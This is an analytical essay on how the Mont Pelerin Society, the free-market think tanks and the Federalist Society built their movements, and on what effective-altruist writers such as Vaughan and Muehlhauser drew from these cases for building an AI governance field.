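# The Mont Pelerin Society and the Federalist Society as models for building an AI governance field

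## How two political movements became examples for AI governance

AI governance is the research, policy work and institutions concerned with how people develop and use artificial intelligence, especially its most advanced forms. People in the field study the problems that powerful AI systems could cause and what governments and companies could do about them, and they draft proposals. The field is young, and *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, aimed to map it partly because neither insiders nor outsiders had a clear picture of its research programmes.

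Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, was an early source of money for work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to EA and now called Coefficient Giving, began funding AI governance in about 2015. It directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Much of what such a funder can do for a young field is field-building, the deliberate work of enlarging it through fellowships, conferences, courses, research centres and grants.

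Some writers in effective altruism asked how earlier groups had built a field, and they became interested in two political cases. One was the Mont Pelerin Society, an association of free-market scholars. The economist Friedrich Hayek started it in 1947, when he invited 36 people, most of them economists, to discuss the fate of classical liberalism at a time when central planning had more support. In his 1949 essay "The Intellectuals and Socialism", Hayek described how ideas reach the public through journalists, teachers, writers and other "second-hand dealers in ideas", and urged liberals to be as openly utopian as the socialists.

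A generation later, in 1982, conservative students who felt out of place in mostly liberal American law schools founded the Federalist Society. It grew by holding debates, talks and conferences. By December 2016 it reported more than 10,000 law students and 60,000 legal professionals as members, according to Ballotpedia's *The Federalist Society*. It is part of what historians call the conservative legal movement, the network of scholars, lawyers, judges, funders and organisations that challenged liberal dominance of American law from the 1970s on.

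### Why a funder looked to history

From Open Philanthropy's perspective, AI risk in the mid-2010s came closer to having more money than ideas, unlike most young fields. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Luke Muehlhauser (2017) wrote that AI risk was the focus area where the relevant fields looked most nascent and where the funder was likeliest to apply any lessons soon. In a later post, *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, he wrote that the organisation had struggled since about 2015 to find AI governance grants with a high return. In the meantime, according to the same post, it supported work that included scholarships, career advice and professional networks.

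If there are too few experts to fund, a funder has to help produce some. It can't easily learn how by trial and error, because there is only one field of AI governance and a fellowship programme may take fifteen or twenty years to show its worth. The histories of other fields are poor evidence, but they are about the best available. The shortage of experts has persisted, and in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026), a plan for Coefficient Giving's new public policy team, Caleb Watney still expects the constraint to be people, not funding.

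A field such as geriatrics trains experts who advise whoever is in charge, while a movement tries to help its side win. The Mont Pelerin Society and the Federalist Society did some of both. A funder who borrows from them needs to know whether it wants to build a field or a movement, because the methods that recruit committed allies may be bad at producing advisers whom opponents trust.

### Vaughan on the neoliberals

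Neoliberalism here means the movement that began in the 1930s to revive and update free-market liberalism against central planning. In December 2016, Kerry Vaughan's *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals* presented it as a case study for people building effective altruism (EA), without endorsing neoliberal policy. Vaughan chose it because it had gone from outcast to the dominant view in economics in around forty years, and because its leaders seemed to have planned that rise and written down how they did it, whereas many social movements start because of an outside event.

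The first lessons Vaughan drew were about academic standing, utopian vision and talent. EA people were tempted to chase money, recruits and attention, which are easy to count, but the neoliberals' record suggested that a serious scholarly community was also worth building. EA had so far lacked the courage to be utopian, and might try it, carefully. It had also tended to look for people existing EA organisations might want to hire, when it could have been developing thinkers. This advice is for EA in general, and the article does not mention AI.

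Vaughan warned that nearly all successful movements rewrite their history, sometimes by leaving out awkward facts and sometimes more blatantly, as when people call Elon Musk the founder of Tesla although he joined at an early investment round. Even a perfect history would not show that tactics from the 1940s work today. Vaughan therefore wanted readers to treat the case as a source of ideas and to test those ideas with arguments that do not rely on the precedent.

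That warning applies to the article itself, because its account of what the neoliberals did right is largely their own. Its list of tactics comes from *Waging the War of Ideas*, a publication of the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs in London, and from a working paper by Sabina Alkire and Angus Ritchie on why free-market economists succeeded. Vaughan drew most of the closing cautions from less friendly historians. These cautions concern luck, business interests distorting the programme, and faith in markets that went beyond the evidence.

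Readers on the EA Forum, where Vaughan also posted the piece, went further. One objected that nobody had treated Hayek's work as a blueprint. Hayek belonged to the Austrian school, still a small minority among economists, while the Chicago school, which won far more mainstream recognition, used different methods and had mostly loose ties to the activists. The reader thought the growth of neoliberalism looked more like spontaneous order, Hayek's phrase for order that nobody designed, than like a plan being carried out. The reader also doubted the scale of the victory, since by several measures economic freedom in the United States had stayed flat or declined.

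Another reader asked whether neoliberalism might simply have been a more correct model of how the world works, in which case its organisers deserve less credit. Someone replied that true ideas can fail for lack of strategy, citing the doctor who discovered that handwashing prevents infection but explained it badly, antagonised his colleagues and died in an asylum. A third reader pointed out that handwashing caught on anyway a few decades later, so perhaps good organisation mainly changes how soon a sound idea is accepted. That seems a fair reading of the handwashing case, but a delay that long would still matter to people who believe they have less than a few decades.

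### Muehlhauser's wider survey

Muehlhauser published his study in April 2017 and updated it that August. It was an internal research project that a grantmaker made public, and it discusses AI from the start. He chose cases based on some combination of how closely they resembled the AI-risk field, as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and whether good sources on their history were available. After that, the study rarely mentions AI, and it never explains which lessons would apply to which parts of AI policy.

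The two texts are not independent. Muehlhauser notes in his bibliography that early discussions of Vaughan's article alerted him to neoliberalism as a promising case, and that Vaughan had taken the points about strategy largely from Alkire and Ritchie. Their shared admiration for Hayek's patience is therefore weaker evidence than two separate findings would be. Muehlhauser did check the story against other histories, by supporters and critics, and thought it roughly accurate, but that it understated the role of luck and, above all, of big business.

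He read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories for the project, but looked fairly thoroughly at only one field, bioethics. His studies of the rest were quicker and "more impressionistic", and he called them even more likely to be mistaken. He wanted to spend under ten hours on the conservative legal movement, and relied mainly on a single book, Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). He thought it was perhaps the most impressive history he had consulted, and the few other sources he tried seemed to agree with it. This was a reasonable approach for an outsider, but EA readers who learned about the Federalist Society from the study essentially got a hurried summary of Teles's book.

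Muehlhauser's main finding is that people have already tried most of the obvious ways to build up a young field, and that these often work. For an academic subject, that means paying for workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, centres and calls for proposals. For an advocacy community, it means student clubs, local gatherings and popular media. He also found that fields differ hugely in who pays for them, how actively the funders steer, and how much of the growth comes from deliberate effort rather than events outside anyone's control.

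Bioethics shows what he had in mind. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the presumed authorities on medical ethics. When heart transplants and research scandals made the subject urgent, the profession mostly left it alone, and theologians and philosophers took it up. The Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for the Hastings Center, the first major institute for bioethics. The Kennedy Foundation paid for a second at Georgetown, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84 percent of schools did by 1984. Muehlhauser estimated that the funders spent a total of $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He concluded that they had done the obvious things and "got lucky" in how large the effect was, because they were filling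 a gap that doctors had left. He guessed that the field would have grown much more slowly without them.

The finding that ordinary field-building methods "often work" makes them sensible to try, but it is weak evidence of how often they succeed. Muehlhauser drew his candidates from Open Philanthropy's earlier research on the history of philanthropy, including a page titled "Philanthropy's Success Stories", from *The Almanac of American Philanthropy*, and from colleagues' suggestions. These sources presumably favour grants that people remember because something came of them. They are unlikely to include a foundation that paid for three conferences and a fellowship in a subject that then died out.

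### Fields that took another path

Muehlhauser also included two fields that stayed small. Cryonics is the freezing of people whom medicine can no longer keep alive, in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Companies had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposal to build tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom. In both fields, early advocates courted a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and they spoke dismissively of established science in neighbouring fields. Scientists in those fields retaliated. According to a cryonicist's history, which Muehlhauser flags as possibly biased, specialists in low-temperature biology changed their societies' bylaws to keep cryonicists out. Eric Drexler, who had created molecular nanotechnology, was largely excluded when the US government launched its own nanotechnology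 programme.

Muehlhauser was very unsure that these habits had made much difference, since both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful. The two fields are therefore weak evidence for a rule of doing the technical work first and being polite to the computer scientists.

American environmentalism, by contrast, was a large success that no small group of donors planned. Foundations gave seed money to many of the new organisations of the 1960s and 1970s, but the biggest groups came to rely on individuals and small donors. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. Some of the movement's best results were close to accidental. The 1969 law that lets campaigners sue federal agencies over missing environmental impact statements was a senator's project, and the major environmental organisations seem to have had almost no hand in it.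 Muehlhauser also stressed that free-market policies reward rich businesses, which can then pay for more advocacy, whereas the benefits of environmental protection are spread thinly and some don't go to humans at all. He therefore found the environmentalists' success more surprising than the free-market movement's.

### Who has cited the precedents since

Little was written about either movement later. The *Bibliography of EA writings about fields and movements of interest to EA*, last updated in April 2024, lists one text on the conservative legal movement, by Muehlhauser, and two on neoliberalism, one by Muehlhauser and one by Vaughan. The compiler says the list is probably incomplete, but it covers subjects as varied as general semantics, Mohism and the fat acceptance movement. Its entries on environmentalism include a 2018 piece written for people concerned with existential risk, but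 it lists no similar piece on either society.

*EA should learn from the Neoliberal movement* (Marius Hobbhahn, 2022) recommends that EA work more closely with the Neoliberal Project, a present-day group with a podcast, local chapters and a strong following on Twitter and Reddit. Hobbhahn wanted EA to invite the group's members to conferences and copy its skill with social media. The post has a different subject from the rest of the series, though it looks like a later entry. It originally opened with a reference to Vaughan's article, but Hobbhahn deleted that sentence as too confusing after a commenter pointed out that Hayek and Friedman had no part in the modern project.

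A more closely related text is *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. It builds on a remark by Friedman, the Chicago economist who had attended the first Mont Pelerin meeting, that what governments do in a crisis depends on the ideas lying around. With AI in mind, the post advises people who want radical policy change to publish predictions and keep a binder of proposals ready. It mentions neither society, though one commenter briefly cites the conservative legal movement as an example of slowly shifting what politicians will consider. Another notes that political scientists have written extensively about "focusing events" independently of Friedman.

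That second comment is a useful caution against reading too much into a resemblance. Watney also wants well-vetted ideas "on the shelf" for when policy suddenly changes, which sounds very like Friedman. But he takes the idea from political scientists' concept of punctuated equilibrium, in which long periods of stability are broken by bursts of change, and he mentions neither the Mont Pelerin Society nor the Federalist Society in his plan.

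## How Hayek and the Mont Pelerin Society tried to change opinion

### From scholars to politicians

The strategy that later admirers found in the neoliberals comes mostly from one short essay, Hayek's *The Intellectuals and Socialism*. Hayek began by arguing that socialism had never started as a working-class movement. Theorists constructed it, and intellectuals took it up and persuaded workers to adopt it only after long effort. By his account, socialist ideals had won over the more active intellectuals in Germany by the end of the nineteenth century and in England and France by about the First World War, years before those ideals shaped policy. He thought the United States had just reached the same point.

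Scholars and original thinkers produce the ideas, but hardly anyone gets them directly from these people, so second-hand dealers pass them on. Hayek counted journalists, teachers, ministers, radio commentators, novelists and cartoonists as dealers, along with scientists and doctors when they talk about things outside their own field. A dealer needn't be an expert in anything or especially clever, but must be able to talk readily on many subjects and hear of new ideas early. *The IEA begins*, a talk by Kristian Niemietz for visitors to the Institute of Economic Affairs, compares the dealers to shops, because few people get their politics directly from obscure scholars, just as few buy their beer from the brewery.

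Hayek's "second-hand dealers in ideas" also choose which ideas to spread. He thought that they can't judge most ideas on their merits, so they ask whether an idea fits their picture of a modern world. Engineers had mastered nature by planning, for example, so planning society seemed sensible too. A businessman who pointed out the flaws in one plan wouldn't persuade them, because someone first had to refute the general idea, and that was abstract work for philosophers and theorists. Owners couldn't easily override the dealers either. Newspapers owned by capitalists had helped to spread socialism because their staff believed in it.

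Hayek thought that once the more active intellectuals had adopted an idea, its wider acceptance was "almost automatic and irresistible". In his view, politicians came last and could do little against public opinion that others had already formed.

This story is plausible but has little evidence behind it. The order of events in a few countries doesn't show what caused what, and intellectuals may have been responding to workers, who were also winning the vote and forming unions in those decades. Hayek argues least for the "almost automatic" step, which matters most to the theory. He also remarks that most economists had probably never favoured socialism, yet it spread anyway. If so, winning over the experts is not enough, which is hard to reconcile with Vaughan's lesson that academic influence was the neoliberals' main source of power.

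### Why the socialists were ahead

Hayek thought that the more intelligent and well-meaning intellectuals were, the more likely they were to be socialists, and he did not see socialist intellectuals as dishonest or selfish. Part of his explanation was that able people who are content with society have many routes to influence, while for the discontented the best route is often writing or teaching. Talented writers and teachers would therefore lean left even if talented people in general did not.

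For half a century, only socialists had described a future society worth working towards. Liberals had won their main demands in the nineteenth century and turned to matters of detail. The socialists' vision also shifted the middle ground, because people who assume that the truth lies between two extremes would find almost any socialist proposal reasonable as long as somebody else had proposed something more drastic.

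Liberal thinkers still had some access to power, which they kept by seeming practical. They would have lost it if they had speculated about first principles, so they worked within existing opinion and did nothing to change it. As opinion moved away from their views, even their modest proposals became impossible.

The courage to be utopian, for Hayek, meant offering a programme that went beyond what was politically possible, working for it however remote success might be, and leaving the compromises to politicians. He thought free trade might excite people but a "reasonable freedom of trade" would not. The proposals still had to be workable, because he expected an impracticable suggestion to hurt a liberal in a way it would not hurt a socialist. He also did not want a party line, because a demand for orthodoxy would repel the people he hoped to attract. Niemietz concedes that Hayek never explained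 what any of this meant in practice.

### The Society and its money

Hayek had started organising well before he wrote the essay. In August 1938, 26 thinkers met in Paris to discuss a book by Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who rejected both economic planning and old-fashioned laissez-faire. One of them, Alexander Rüstow, coined the word "neoliberalism" for the alternative they wanted, but the war interrupted their work.

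In 1944 Hayek published *The Road to Serfdom*, which argued that central planning leads towards tyranny even when the planners mean well. *Reader's Digest* printed an abridged version the next year. *Mountain Views*, The Nation's review of the historian Angus Burgin's *The Great Persuasion*, describes how the abridgement changed the argument. The full text accepted social insurance, limits on working hours and some public works. The *Digest* cut passages on how a minimum wage might be compatible with competition and kept the warnings about totalitarianism. Orders for reprints reached a million, many of them from companies that gave copies to their employees. Hayek disliked the simplified reading, though his theory of second-hand dealers would largely have predicted it.

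The Mont Pelerin Society first met in April 1947, at a hotel in Switzerland. Vaughan's figure of 36 participants seems slightly low, since The Nation and John Taylor, a former president of the Society, both give 39. Taylor says in the Hoover Institution's *The Mont Pèlerin Society* that about half were economists. The Society's statement of aims ruled out propaganda, party ties and any rigid orthodoxy.

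The founders seem to know what they are doing in Vaughan's history, but in Burgin's, as The Nation reports it, they are unsure of themselves and disagree about a great deal. The Chicago economist Frank Knight and the German economist Wilhelm Röpke worried that unregulated markets damaged people's morals, while Ludwig von Mises wanted less self-criticism and a louder defence of markets. Milton Friedman, who had few doubts about markets, became the leading figure in the 1950s. A quarrel nearly destroyed the Society around 1960, and Röpke left. When Friedman became its president in 1970, he thought it might be best to close it, because the meetings had turned into pleasant "tourist attractions".

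Universities were slow to hire people like Hayek, so outside money helped. The Volker Fund, a small foundation started by a Kansas City furniture manufacturer, was spending about $1 million a year on free-market projects by the late 1940s. It helped pay Hayek's salary at the University of Chicago for ten years and Mises's at New York University, and it gave money to the Society.

Vaughan's claim that Hayek then worked to establish the Chicago school of economics looks wrong, or at least greatly overstated. Knight, Jacob Viner and Henry Simons were teaching at Chicago long before Hayek arrived in 1950, and the forum reader who doubted that Hayek was the movement's architect pointed out that he was never one of the school's central figures. Hayek did play some part, since according to Muehlhauser he arranged the Volker money that brought Aaron Director, a founder of law and economics, to Chicago.

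### Fisher's institute

Antony Fisher, a former fighter pilot, read the *Reader's Digest* version of *The Road to Serfdom* and went to see Hayek in London. He asked whether he should enter politics. Hayek told him to reach the intellectuals first, because politicians would follow them. Fisher later made money by bringing factory-farmed chicken to Britain, and in 1955 he used some of it to start the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA).

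Ralph Harris ran the IEA from 1957, and Arthur Seldon oversaw its publications. They applied free-market economics to current problems and left big new theories to the scholars. By 1987 the institute had 250 corporate supporters and more than 300 publications, according to Vaughan. Fisher also founded what is now the Atlas Network, which created 36 more institutes in 18 countries on the IEA's model.

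It's hard to say how much these institutes changed. Vaughan quotes Atlas's claim that without the IEA and its imitators there would have been no Margaret Thatcher, quite possibly no Ronald Reagan, and eventually no Soviet economic collapse. Atlas is not a neutral source, because Fisher founded it. Counts of publications and institutes measure activity rather than influence. In one anecdote from the late 1970s, Thatcher interrupts a colleague at a party meeting, bangs Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* on the table and announces that this is what the party believes. The story is decent evidence that she admired Hayek, but poor evidence that she would have governed differently without the IEA.

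### Keeping alternatives ready

For most of the Society's first 25 years, the main parties in Britain and America accepted a managed economy of the kind John Maynard Keynes had proposed. Even Richard Nixon, a Republican president, called himself a Keynesian in 1971. The same year, the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates began to collapse. An oil crisis followed, and inflation and unemployment rose together, a combination called stagflation. Standard Keynesian models had trouble explaining this because they treated inflation and unemployment as a trade-off.

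Thatcher took office in 1979 and Reagan won the presidency in 1980. Paul Volcker, whom Jimmy Carter had appointed to chair the Federal Reserve in 1979, restricted the money supply, broadly as Friedman's school advised. US inflation fell from 14.8 percent in March 1980 to below 3 percent in 1983.

Friedman used his remark about the ideas lying around to explain why ideas like his were suddenly in demand. It comes from his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, quoted in *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023). In the same preface, he wrote that "Only a crisis — actual or perceived — produces real change" and that the thinker's basic job is to develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them alive until politicians need one. Political scientists would call the crisis a policy window, a short period in which large changes become possible. Larry Kramer's *Beyond Neoliberalism*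 quotes Friedman making much the same point in April 1978, a year before Thatcher's victory, so this wasn't only hindsight.

Friedman's argument and Hayek's make different predictions, though admirers tend to treat them as the same. Hayek expected politicians to change course after the second-hand dealers in ideas had changed public opinion. On Friedman's account, an idea could be adopted even if most journalists had disliked it for decades, as long as somebody had worked it out by the time the existing policy failed.

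The 1970s look more like Friedman's version. A member of the Society, writing on Econlib, says that the overwhelming majority of journalists were socialists even at the height of Reagan's and Thatcher's success. "Socialists" is surely too strong, but if most journalists were unsympathetic, politicians changed course before most journalists had been persuaded. In *Masters of the Universe* (2014), a history based on archives and interviews, Daniel Stedman Jones argues that the breakthrough depended on the economic crisis of the 1970s and on the left's acceptance that it needed new policies.

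Vaughan's example of seizing such a moment is Chile, but the passage confuses the order of events. It describes a coup, then inflation soaring to 140 percent under the socialist president Salvador Allende, then a coup that removes him. There was only one coup, in 1973, which ended Allende's government and led to the dictatorship of Augusto Pinochet. Pinochet then turned to the "Chicago Boys", Chilean economists who had trained at the University of Chicago, where Friedman taught. Vaughan credits their reforms with large falls in inflation and poverty.

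The passage does not mention what the regime did to its opponents. Vaughan mentions its "massive human rights abuses" only much later, when discussing how the movement compromised itself, and the harm described there is to the neoliberals' reputation. Chile is also a poor example of Hayek's method. Pinochet had no need to persuade journalists, teachers or voters, so the episode shows only that trained economists can be useful to a dictator.

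### How Vaughan's lessons hold up

Luck undermines the lesson of patience more than any other. Hayek's followers avoided party politics and waited, and Vaughan treats this as one of their strengths. But Vaughan also quotes Stedman Jones on how easily things could have gone differently. Labour might have gained from the deep recession of Thatcher's first years if it had chosen the moderate Denis Healey as its leader, or if there had been no Falklands War. Preparation usually helps in a crisis, but the Society did not cause stagflation, and an equally patient group whose crisis never came would have had little to show for its work.

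Cultivating talent takes money, and Vaughan's article describes donors endowing professorships and supporting young economists when universities would not. Muehlhauser suggests that business support may be the single biggest reason neoliberalism succeeded. The movement had a constituency, a group that gains from its proposals and so has reason to fund and defend them. Burgin's reviewer in The Nation similarly argues that Hayek's circle had ample support from parts of the business world even when it felt most alone.

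Business funding is probably the strongest rival to ideas as an explanation, but it doesn't explain the timing. American businessmen had been fighting the New Deal since the 1930s, and for about forty years they mostly lost. It seems more likely that their money kept the ideas in circulation and that the crisis then gave politicians a reason to try them.

Backers can also change what a movement stands for. Hayek knew this, and in his essay he quoted Lord Acton on the danger of allies whose aims differ from one's own. The free-market think tanks said donors had no control over what they published, but Vaughan isn't sure that this kept them independent. Governments that preached market discipline kept rescuing banks, although the theory implied reckless lenders should take their losses. The Chicago economists' views also shifted in a way that would have suited corporate donors. Simons had called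 monopoly power the "great enemy of democracy", but the later school thought monopolies fairly harmless and worried more about trade unions. Its members may have had good scholarly reasons for the change.

Utopian vision carries a risk of dogmatism. John Blundell, who ran the IEA from 1993 to 2009, wrote that he would favor freedom even if socialism came with prosperity, a view that no economic evidence could change. Vaughan, drawing on Stedman Jones, connects this kind of faith to the financial deregulation that preceded the 2008 crash, but warns against blaming one policy agenda for a crisis that so few people foresaw. The Society's founders had promised to avoid orthodoxy, but within about fifteen years Röpke was complaining that it had stopped questioning old free-market beliefs.

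Hayek won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1974 and Friedman in 1976, and the academic standing this gave them presumably helped when politicians looked for advice. Whether the movement won overall depends on the measure. The forum reader who doubted the victory noted that American welfare programmes grew in the 1960s and regulation in the 1970s, and that Reagan only trimmed them. Kramer, who wants to replace neoliberalism, admits that regulation hardly disappeared. He thinks the movement won by changing what people took for granted, since even Bill Clinton and Barack Obama designed their policies around markets. Both could be right if the neoliberals changed people's assumptions more than they shrank the state.

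Kramer also concedes that neoliberal policies appeared to work, as interest rates fell and growth resumed in the 1980s. This bears on whether the neoliberals simply had the better model, because good organisation can get a proposal to a government but can't bring down inflation.

### An attempt from the left

Kramer's essay began as a 2018 memo to the board of the Hewlett Foundation, a large American grantmaker, when he was its president. The historian Quinn Slobodian, in *The New Paradigm*, describes the memo as a plan to reverse-engineer the neoliberal project and replace it with a different economic philosophy. The board approved $10 million over two years and then another $50 million over five, according to the foundation's *Economy and Society Grantmaking Strategy* (2020).

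Kramer drew lessons from the early free-market funders, who had backed people more than projects, accepted results they couldn't measure, and waited. He also stressed that nobody had been in charge, and thought the movement would probably have failed if anyone had insisted on tighter coordination. This is close to the forum reader's view that neoliberalism grew without a central plan, although Kramer still calls the effort intentional.

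Hewlett's money went to scholars, journals and research groups. One grant of $600,000 supported the Law and Political Economy Project at Yale, and Hewlett also paid for a 2019 issue of the journal *Democracy* on what should follow neoliberalism. Within two years, several contributors to the issue had jobs in the Biden administration. Lina Khan, a founding member of the Yale project, was soon running the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. Slobodian called this "an astonishing success", but noted that Hewlett had also funded one of his projects and the symposium he was writing for.

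He thought their record in office was mixed. By early 2022 the administration had pursued antitrust cases against Facebook and backed a global minimum tax on companies, but its main spending bill had stalled in the Senate. It's also unclear how much of this Hewlett caused, since Khan had made her name with an article on Amazon in 2017, before the programme existed.

The member of the Society who replied on Econlib doubted that the two efforts had much in common. The free-market thinkers waited more than thirty years for friendly politicians, and their leading theorists never took government posts, whereas the Hewlett group was in office almost at once. According to the member, the founders mainly wanted to talk with people who wouldn't be outraged by their views. The Society had about 400 members in the 1980s. Hayek later grew more critical of his strategy because he had decided that human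 instincts make markets hard to accept. A member naturally prefers to describe the Society as a study circle, but Hayek's advice to Fisher shows that he wanted more than conversation. The objection about timing is still sound, because placing allies in an administration is quicker than changing what the next generation believes, and the next election can remove them.

Critics on the left have since become harsher. *Inderjeet Parmar on the Hewlett Foundation* (2026) uses the foundation's archives and grant records to argue that Hewlett moderates radical change and protects the corporate order it belongs to. Parmar notes that Hewlett also funded American Compass, a conservative group that helped shape parts of Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a second Trump term.

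In a later essay, *Post-Neoliberalism is the New Centrism*, Slobodian complains that the new movement has no shared enemy. The original neoliberals disagreed about method but were united against socialism, whereas the Harvard conference he attended seemed designed for everyone to get along. He does think world trade has broken with neoliberal rules, and he dates the break to Donald Trump's trade policy in 2017, the year before Hewlett's board approved its first grant.

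## How the Federalist Society built a network of lawyers

### Liberal lawyers and the first conservative response

In the 1970s American conservatives could win elections and still lose in court. Steven Teles, the political scientist whose book Muehlhauser relied on, traces the problem to the 1930s. In Muehlhauser's summary, New Deal agencies hired many liberal-leaning lawyers, who later moved into private firms, law faculties and civil rights groups. The Ford Foundation began spending heavily on liberal legal organisations and law school programmes in the 1950s. In 1963 the Supreme Court ordered states to provide lawyers for defendants who couldn't afford one, which created more jobs that tended to attract left-leaning lawyers. By the late 1960s, law students mostly took public-spirited legal work to mean liberal legal work.

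Business tried to respond in the same way. In 1971 Lewis Powell, whom Richard Nixon was about to nominate to the Supreme Court, sent the US Chamber of Commerce a memo urging companies to fight in the courts. Business leaders then helped set up dozens of legal groups, but many weren't very effective, according to *Conservative Legal Advocacy Organizations and Constitutional Change in the Roberts Court* (Southworth, 2025). Most were regional, like the Pacific Legal Foundation, so they specialised by region instead of by area of law, and were far from Washington as power shifted there. They mostly reacted to what liberals did. The Claremont Review of Books describes their main activity as writing amicus briefs, the arguments that outsiders to a case submit to the court, on matters that interested their business patrons.

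The early firms' patrons were also a problem, because companies often like a regulation that keeps out competitors, whatever they think of free markets in general. *Thoughts on Steven M. Teles, "The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement"*, a law professor's post on The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that the firms sometimes had to drop promising cases because winning would have hurt a powerful backer. Business money had served the free-market economists well, but they could defend competition in the abstract. A law firm has to take a side in a particular case, and its opponent may be one of its funders.

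### The Horowitz report

In 1980 Michael Horowitz, a conservative activist and former liberal Democrat, wrote a report for the Sarah Scaife Foundation telling conservative funders that most of what they had paid for wasn't working. He thought liberal legal groups had succeeded mainly because their directors and staff were brilliant, though sympathetic judges had helped. He argued that conservatives needed better lawyers, and clients other than large corporations. They should organise by issue, do most of their work near Washington, and compete with liberals in the universities. He also wanted them to stop pursuing easily measured activities, such as amicus briefs, and prepare for a long intellectual contest.

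Part of his argument was the moral one that an idealistic student had to be able to see that someone could be caring and intellectual and still reject the left's views. The Lever's *The Other Memo* quotes his hope of winning "youthful loyalties" on campus. He also complained that conservatives had no say in selecting judges.

The report circulated among donors, and many foundations withdrew money from the activities Horowitz had criticised and, as Southworth describes, gave the lawyers more freedom to choose their own strategy, a shift that took until the 1990s to complete. Two new firms, the Center for Individual Rights (1989) and the Institute for Justice (1991), relied mostly on donors who cared about the principles and had no stake in the cases. The Institute for Justice modelled itself on the legal arm of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and looked for sympathetic clients such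 as minority homeowners. Both firms took important cases to the Supreme Court, and Teles writes that none of the older firms came close to their record.

That comparison probably gives the report too much credit. By 1991, Republican presidents had been appointing federal judges for a decade, so the better firms were also arguing in friendlier courts. The older firms were also sometimes more effective than Horowitz suggested. In a 1978 case about corporate spending on ballot measures, several of them filed amicus briefs alongside the Chamber of Commerce. Powell, by then a justice, wrote the 5–4 ruling for the corporate side and drew on a theory from the briefs. The decision later became a key precedent for *Citizens United*, which allowed companies to spend unlimited amounts in elections.

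### Four things the Society did

The students who founded the Federalist Society began by inviting speakers who disagreed with their professors. In 1982 they held a conference at Yale with $15,000 from the Institute for Educational Affairs, which several conservative foundations funded. About 200 students came to hear speakers including Robert Bork and Antonin Scalia. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *A Federalist Solution*, the organisers then wrote a 15-page proposal for "an effective national conservative legal network" and were starting chapters within months. By about 2011 the Society had a chapter at every accredited American law school, and its student chapters had held 1,280 events in a year.

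Teles describes four functions. The first is recruiting, since a debate between two good speakers draws a crowd and some of the crowd will join. The second is training. Members learn the arguments and become more confident in them, and running a chapter gives a student some practice at leadership. The third is making conservative legal ideas respectable. Originalists think the Constitution keeps the meaning it had when it was written and ratified, and a student who has watched a well-known professor argue seriously with one is less likely to regard that view as fringe. The fourth, which Teles thinks may be the most important, is helping people meet, so that they hear about jobs, find collaborators and later know whom to recommend.

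Taking no official positions helped the Society build its network. Libertarians and social conservatives disagree on many issues, and a vote on abortion or drug laws might have split the membership, but both groups could attend the same debates.

Teles argues above all that the networks and appointments were by-products. Lawyers and students came mainly because the events were interesting, and he thinks the Society produced contacts well because it didn't aim at them directly. He accepts that some members were opportunists. If the Society had advertised itself as a way to become a judge, it would presumably have attracted many more of them, and employers would have learned much less about someone's beliefs from their membership.

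This is persuasive about the members but less so about the organisers, who named a network as the goal in their 1982 proposal. Eugene Meyer, who ran the Society for decades, told Philanthropy Roundtable that it was training future leaders who would eventually bring about the outcomes it wanted. So an imitator can aim for a network from the start, as long as its events would be worth attending without one.

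### Manne's seminars and Olin's money

Law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, is the easiest part of the conservative legal movement to measure. It grew out of the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, and some of its early success came easily. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, compared writing revolutionary articles in those days to knocking over Coke bottles with a baseball bat.

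Henry Manne, a law professor, did much of the organising and fundraising. He ran several-week economics courses for law professors and similar ones for federal judges. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended, including 67 on the appeals courts. He also raised money for economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of the 33 who did so as Olin fellows went on to academic posts. The John M. Olin Foundation followed his lead and paid for programmes at elite law schools, which put pressure on rival schools to start their own. Between 1985 and 1989, Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million to the field, or over $9 million in 2017 dollars.

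In *Law and Economics*, Farrell (2018) describes a study by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu, who used freedom-of-information requests to find out which judges had gone to Manne's seminars and then analysed their decisions. They found that judges used more economic language after attending and decided economic cases more conservatively. This is much better evidence of influence than attendance figures, which don't show whether anyone ruled differently.

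The fellowship numbers are weaker evidence, because able students often become professors anyway. In 2000 the Olin Foundation's staff noted with satisfaction that 61 former fellows from a separate programme at Yale held posts in American law schools. One of those fellows, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy, recalled few benefits beyond an annual invitation to a reception. Yale based financial aid only on need, so Olin's money replaced aid Yale would have provided anyway and freed it to spend its own funds on things Olin would have disliked.

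Law and economics also did not turn out quite as the Olin Foundation had intended when it funded the field. As the field became mainstream, moderate liberals came to dominate it and the work became more mathematical. Olin's officers had accepted this risk because they thought economics was still likely to be more conservative than whatever else law schools might teach.

### What Teles concluded

Teles's first lesson is the value of honest criticism. The Horowitz report was useful because it attacked almost everything the funders had built, and they acted on it. He also found that existing organisations changed little. New ones did most of the important work, and the old ones adapted much later, if at all.

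He describes the funders' approach as "spread betting". They backed many projects, kept the ones that seemed to work, and were willing to wait decades for results. They relied more on their own judgement of the people involved than on numbers. This may be right for goals as vague as changing the climate of opinion, but a funder who relies on trusted friends can also go on believing in a programme long after it has stopped achieving anything. Yale's fellowships complicate the choice between judgement and numbers, because the staff there relied on a number that turned out to be misleading.

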